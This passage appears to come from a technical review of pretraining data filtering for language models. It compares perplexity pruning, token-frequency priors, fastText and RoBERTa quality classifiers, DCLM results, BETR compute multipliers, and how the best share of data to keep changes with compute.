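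The rise in test perplexity is not necessarily harmless either. A model that predicts code and scientific papers less well has lost some ability in those areas, to which the 33 tasks give little weight. The fall in symbolic problem solving may reflect the same loss.

### Word frequencies instead of a model

Even a small reference model may be more than the job requires. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced it with a table of token frequencies. They call a token's share of all tokens in the corpus its prior, meaning its probability before one knows the context. For each block of text they calculate two numbers:

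- the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' priors
- the standard deviation of the priors

They then discard the blocks whose mean or standard deviation is furthest from the median. A page of line breaks has an unusually high mean, because line breaks are among the most common tokens, and a stray page in a foreign language has an unusually low one. A list of nouns without any grammar tends to have an unusual standard deviation. When they marked the most extreme 10% of Dolma blocks by perplexity and by mean, nearly half of those with outlying perplexities also had outlying means.

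Seo and colleagues compared this method with perplexity filtering on a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma, following much of Ankner's setup. Each method kept half the text, and perplexity filtering kept the text with mid-range perplexity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and tested them on 20 tasks from the same suite, again rescaling accuracy.

| Category | No filter | Perplexity | Prior-based |
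|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Common sense | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

The comparison supports Ankner's finding that medium selection helps on Dolma. Symbolic problem solving also got worse, as it did in Ankner's results, but by much more. Perplexity filtering scored slightly higher than the prior-based filter in three of the five categories. The prior-based filter had the higher average because it did better at language understanding and lost less in symbolic problem solving. These models trained on only about four tokens per parameter, so a one-point difference may not hold in longer runs. The order was the same at 137 million parameters, with averages of 4.96, 5.26 and 6.65.

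The difference in compute is much clearer. Perplexity filtering took 216 GPU-hours, 160 of them for training the reference model. The prior-based filter took about 15 minutes on ordinary processors, because a 10% sample was enough to estimate the frequencies. Cutting the compute for scoring a thousandfold reduces the whole project's compute far less, because by operation count the reference model used less than a tenth as much compute as training the 1.5-billion-parameter final model. A filter that used almost no compute and chose text as useful as Ankner's would bring the net speedups on the Pile back up from 1.10× to 1.31× for the smaller model and from 1.38× to 1.45× for the larger.

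### Later tests

Some later comparisons cite Ankner's method but test a different one. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a baseline that scored 41.53% on average, against 43.78% for random selection. But that baseline keeps the texts with the lowest perplexity, which Ankner and colleagues had found harmful.

Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested medium selection in *AutoData*, and it did not help. They used a general-purpose model of half a billion parameters to score ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web dataset that Nvidia had already selected with clustering and model-based scores. They kept about 2.6% of the documents and trained final models of five sizes. On CORE, a chance-corrected average over 22 tasks, medium selection did worse than random selection at four of the five sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, medium selection scored 0.2535 and random selection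 scored 0.2609. That gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but there is no sign of a gain.

The test differs from Ankner's in at least three ways. The data had already gone through model-based selection, the reference model was trained on other text, and the band of perplexities was far narrower than the middle half. Any of these could have removed the benefit. Meng and colleagues also had AI agents search for better selection programs. The one the agents found when optimizing for CORE scored 0.2727 at 1.3 billion parameters. It picks half the documents at random and ranks candidates for the other half by several features, including perplexity.

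Perplexity looks like a poor guide to which code samples are useful for training. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample helps a model on programming tasks. The estimates barely varied with perplexity, and the pattern differed between tasks. On a Java benchmark, samples of medium perplexity looked the least useful. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, estimated usefulness rose steadily with perplexity.

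## 2024 to 2026: classifiers, measured compute multipliers and the effect of scale

While researchers were testing perplexity on models with a few billion parameters, developers of larger models mostly turned to quality classifiers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on models with up to 405 billion parameters, describes two kinds. The first is a fastText classifier that predicts whether Wikipedia would cite a text. FastText looks up a list of learned numbers for each word, averages the lists and computes a score from the average.

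The other kind of classifier uses RoBERTa, a small neural network for classifying text. Meta's team gave Llama 2's chat model a written description of their quality requirements and used it to label whether each document in a set of cleaned web pages met them. They trained the classifiers to predict these labels, then scored documents with DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa that runs faster. They built similar classifiers to find pages with code and mathematical reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, with separate classifiers for English web pages, technical subjects and code.

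Meta tested various filtering configurations, but the Llama 3 paper's description of the pretraining data gives no results from those tests and no figure for the training compute that the filters saved.

Classifiers that imitate a language model's judgments can reward style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, studied three classifiers that rate web pages for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5. They had a large model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the best known of the three, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or lower to passing the usual threshold of 3.

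These three classifiers have 110 million parameters each. If developers ran one of them on every token and kept 10% of the text, scoring would add about 5% to the training compute of a 7-billion-parameter model. With fastText, the overhead is close to zero.

### DCLM's comparison at equal scale

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters using a benchmark, DCLM, which has a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe for each model size, so that only the data differs between runs. At the 1B scale, the models have 1.4 billion parameters and train on 28.8 billion tokens, which is Chinchilla-optimal. The baseline is a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web dataset filtered with rules much like Gopher's and then deduplicated. The table gives the score on CORE and the average over all 53 DCLM tasks, both corrected for chance.

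| Filter added to the baseline | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Pages with the most important incoming links (PageRank) | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Language model asked whether each document is useful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Average of the model's top-scoring predictions | 29.2 | 14.7 |
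| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

FastText scored highest on both measures, but it led perplexity filtering by only 0.4 points across all 53 tasks. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between training runs, so the order of the closest methods is uncertain.

For the perplexity filter in this comparison, Li and colleagues trained a 154-million-parameter reference model on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, then kept the web text with the lowest perplexity. Like CCNet's filter, this selects text that resembles a curated corpus. Ankner and colleagues had proposed a different method, which ranked text by difficulty and did best with medium or high perplexity. DCLM therefore shows that a good classifier can beat one kind of perplexity filter, but it has no result for Ankner's.

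A classifier's performance also depends on its training examples. The best classifier was trained on about 200,000 positive examples, which were instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset for training chat assistants, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its negative examples were random documents from the baseline. With 7-billion-parameter models, this classifier gave a CORE score of 41.0. Using Wikipedia as the positive examples gave 35.7, and using a mixture like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 gave 37.5. The original RefinedWeb scored 36.9 at the same scale without a classifier, so the Wikipedia classifier may have lowered the score. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% reduced the best classifier's score from 41.0 to 38.7.

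Finding those examples took experiments, but using small models reduces the compute needed. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several scales and found that scores at the 1B scale had a correlation of 0.956 with those at 7B, although each 1B run took only about 4% of the compute. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), which looks for useful text among low-rated web pages, found that screening runs on 42.8 billion tokens ranked filters in the same order as larger runs.

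### The claim of 6.6 times less compute

The abstract of *DataComp-LM* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model performed similarly to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. The number comes from multiplying parameters by tokens for each model:

(8 billion × 15 trillion) / (7 billion × 2.6 trillion) ≈ 6.6

This is not the compute multiplier of the fastText filter, because the two models differ in much more than the filter. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics datasets to their filtered web text, and raised the share of mathematics to 30% near the end of training. Meta also used models to filter its data, and trained Llama 3 partly on languages other than English, which an English benchmark does not measure.

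The DCLM model was also trained on fewer tokens per parameter than Llama 3 8B, about 370 against roughly 1,900. Each additional token helps less that far beyond the compute-optimal point, so a model that stops training earlier can look very efficient even if its data is no better. The DCLM model scored slightly lower than Llama 3 8B, with 57.1 against 57.6 on CORE and 63.7% against 66.2% on MMLU.

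### Measuring a compute multiplier

Isolating the effect of the data requires training many models on each dataset with the same recipe. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple did this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) to test a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). They observe that developers already choose filters by the benchmark results of the models trained on the filtered data, and BETR makes that target explicit. It compares 10 million web documents with training examples from benchmarks and scores each document by the best rank it gets from any single example. A fastText classifier then learns to recognize the top 10% and scores the rest of the pool.

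They compared 11 datasets as follows:

1. Train 53 models on each dataset, over 500 in total, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion tokens.
2. For each benchmark, fit a formula that predicts the model's loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy.
4. Find the best split between N and D for each compute budget, and predict the average accuracy over ten benchmarks at that split.
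5. At each level of accuracy, divide the compute that one dataset needs by the compute that the other needs, then average these ratios.

The two fitted formulas are:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

accuracy = c₁ / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + c₂

Every symbol except L, N, D and the accuracy is a constant fitted separately for each dataset and benchmark. The loss formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Mizrahi and colleagues could not simply compare training losses, because easier text gives a lower loss whether or not it is useful.

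On the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, BETR needed 55% of the compute that DCLM-Baseline needed (a 1.8× speedup) and 21% of what the unfiltered pool needed (4.7×). DCLM-Baseline is the 10% of the pool that DCLM's fastText classifier scored highest, so that classifier's speedup over no filter is about 2.6× (4.7/1.8), and the appendix reports the same number. The "unfiltered" pool had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, so the 2.6× is in addition to any gain from rule-based filtering.

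This is much more than Ankner's best step speedup of 1.45×, though the two figures come from different datasets and tasks. Scoring with fastText uses so little compute that it barely reduces the gain. On a second pool, Nemotron-CC, which includes 1.9 trillion tokens of model-rephrased text, the DCLM classifier's multiplier was only 1.9×, while BETR's stayed at 4.7×.

### Savings by task

The averages hide very large differences between benchmarks. The table shows compute multipliers over no filter.

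| Benchmark | DCLM classifier, RefinedWeb pool | BETR, RefinedWeb pool | DCLM classifier, Nemotron-CC | BETR, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 8.7 | 13.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
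| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1.0 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Average accuracy | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The DCLM classifier saved about 90% of the compute on ARC-Easy and none on PIQA. A test suite made up mostly of science questions would produce a far larger multiplier than one that tests everyday common sense. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multipliers range from 10.4× on ARC-Easy to 1.8× on WinoGrande. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when a task depends on information concentrated in particular documents.

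BETR also had the advantage of targeting the benchmarks in this table, though it used only their training examples. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted 39 other benchmarks, the multiplier on the RefinedWeb pool fell from 4.7× to 3.1×, which is only about 1.2 times better than the DCLM classifier. This version needed twice as much compute as training on unfiltered data to reach the same accuracy on PIQA.

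The version aimed at the ten benchmarks did not do well elsewhere either. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the RefinedWeb pool and tested them on the 39 other benchmarks. The model that was best on the ten targeted tasks scored 44.2 on these, the same as the model trained without a filter, while the model trained with the DCLM classifier scored 46.3. On symbolic problem solving, the targeted model scored 20.8, below the unfiltered model's 22.5. Ankner's experiments also showed a loss on symbolic problem solving. On Nemotron-CC, the targeted model beat the unfiltered one on the 39 benchmarks but again scored below the model trained with the DCLM classifier.

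### The best share to keep changes with compute

Most of these comparisons kept the top 10% of tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried BETR on Nemotron-CC with the top 3%, 30% and 100%. The best share rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarize the trend with a formula in which C is the training compute:

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Under this formula, the best share doubles each time compute grows 16-fold. It gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and about 22% at 10²³. The closest shares tested were 3% and 30%. The fits used models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is a projection.

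*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar trend in models that match images with captions, because good examples were scarce and had to be repeated. Mizrahi and colleagues saw the trend even when models read each token only once. They suggest that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text.

The rate at which the best share rises is much less certain. On the RefinedWeb pool, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, so doubling the share takes about 140 times more compute, and the projected best share at 10²³ operations was still 10%. Extending the formulas gives a best share of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ for the RefinedWeb pool. The formulas are clearly unreliable that far out, and Mizrahi and colleagues caution that a different curve might fit better near 100%. For a fixed model size of 6.6 billion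 parameters, the best share did not move from 10% to 30% within the range they considered, up to 10²⁴ operations.

The gain from filtering can also shrink as training gets longer. Filtering the RefinedWeb pool with the DCLM classifier raised the average accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on the ten tasks by 5.0 points after 140 billion tokens, but by only 1.5 points after 1.4 trillion. About half of the 5.0-point gain came from MMLU, where the unfiltered model still scored close to chance. A smaller gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a smaller saving in compute, because accuracy rises more slowly late in training.

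A more basic problem is that strict filters leave too little text for the largest models. The multipliers above assume an unlimited supply, but the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, while Llama 3 trained on around 15 trillion.

### Unfiltered text with enough compute

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when text is limited but compute is not. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions. Gopher's rule about common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens, its repetition rules 45.3%, an English-language filter 28.2%, the full RefinedWeb rules 13%, and DCLM's whole pipeline 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for as many passes as helped, then compared the lowest loss each dataset could reach with any amount of compute.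 They averaged the loss over three test sets: C4, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic texts of Cosmopedia.

At low compute, the raw crawl was the worst of the six datasets. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, including the English-filtered one, even though the tests were in English. For the 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of catching up with four of the five.

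The small size of the filtered datasets helps to explain the result. DCLM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, and a model with a billion parameters soon learns what it can from them. Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and the raw crawl still did better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. So a large model gains more from poor text it has not seen than from another pass over good text, though this does not mean that poor text is as useful as good text.

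Mohri and colleagues then tested how much junk a model can tolerate by adding web documents with shuffled word order to the sample. A 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with up to several times as much shuffled text as normal text than it did on the sample alone. A small model did worse with the shuffled text. They think a large model has room to handle the junk separately, and can still learn from it which words occur together. They expect false statements to be more harmful than noise. In a small check of pages related to MMLU questions, at least ten times as many supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

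A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw crawl overtook one trained on the RefinedWeb-filtered version after about one pass over a 670-million-token pool, three over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations.

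They reached similar numbers in two ways, by assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. At 10³⁰ operations, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, and the second implies about 170 trillion. They put the largest known training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1/2,000 as much. The projection extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, which would contain many more duplicates. It covers only RefinedWeb, not DCLM's stricter pipeline.

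These results do not contradict the multipliers from BETR, which compare datasets at equal performance while fresh text is still available. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck. They did not test perplexity pruning, so it is unknown whether or when the raw crawl would overtake a dataset like Ankner's, which keeps half the text instead of 2%.

### Better benchmarks without better loss

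Mohri mainly measured loss, but filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on classifier-selected web text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most choices of the classifier's positive examples, the loss on text like those examples fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two sets of positive examples, the strictest filters led to a higher loss on such text than no filtering.

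The reason lies in what a classifier measures. An ideal one gives a document x the score

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the good examples and in ordinary web text. Suppose document A has a probability of 0.04 in both, while document B has 0.01 in the good examples and 0.001 in web text. A is four times as typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.5 and B scores 0.91. The classifier therefore selects text that is unlike the ordinary web, and not necessarily text that is most like the good examples. Moore-Lewis selection works on the same ratio. DCLM's perplexity filter used only a model of the good text, which may be part of why fastText beat it.

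Mohri's comparison may therefore understate what filtering does for benchmark scores. However, Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on PIQA, ARC-Easy and a benchmark of social situations, and the results followed roughly the same pattern as the losses, though they were much noisier.
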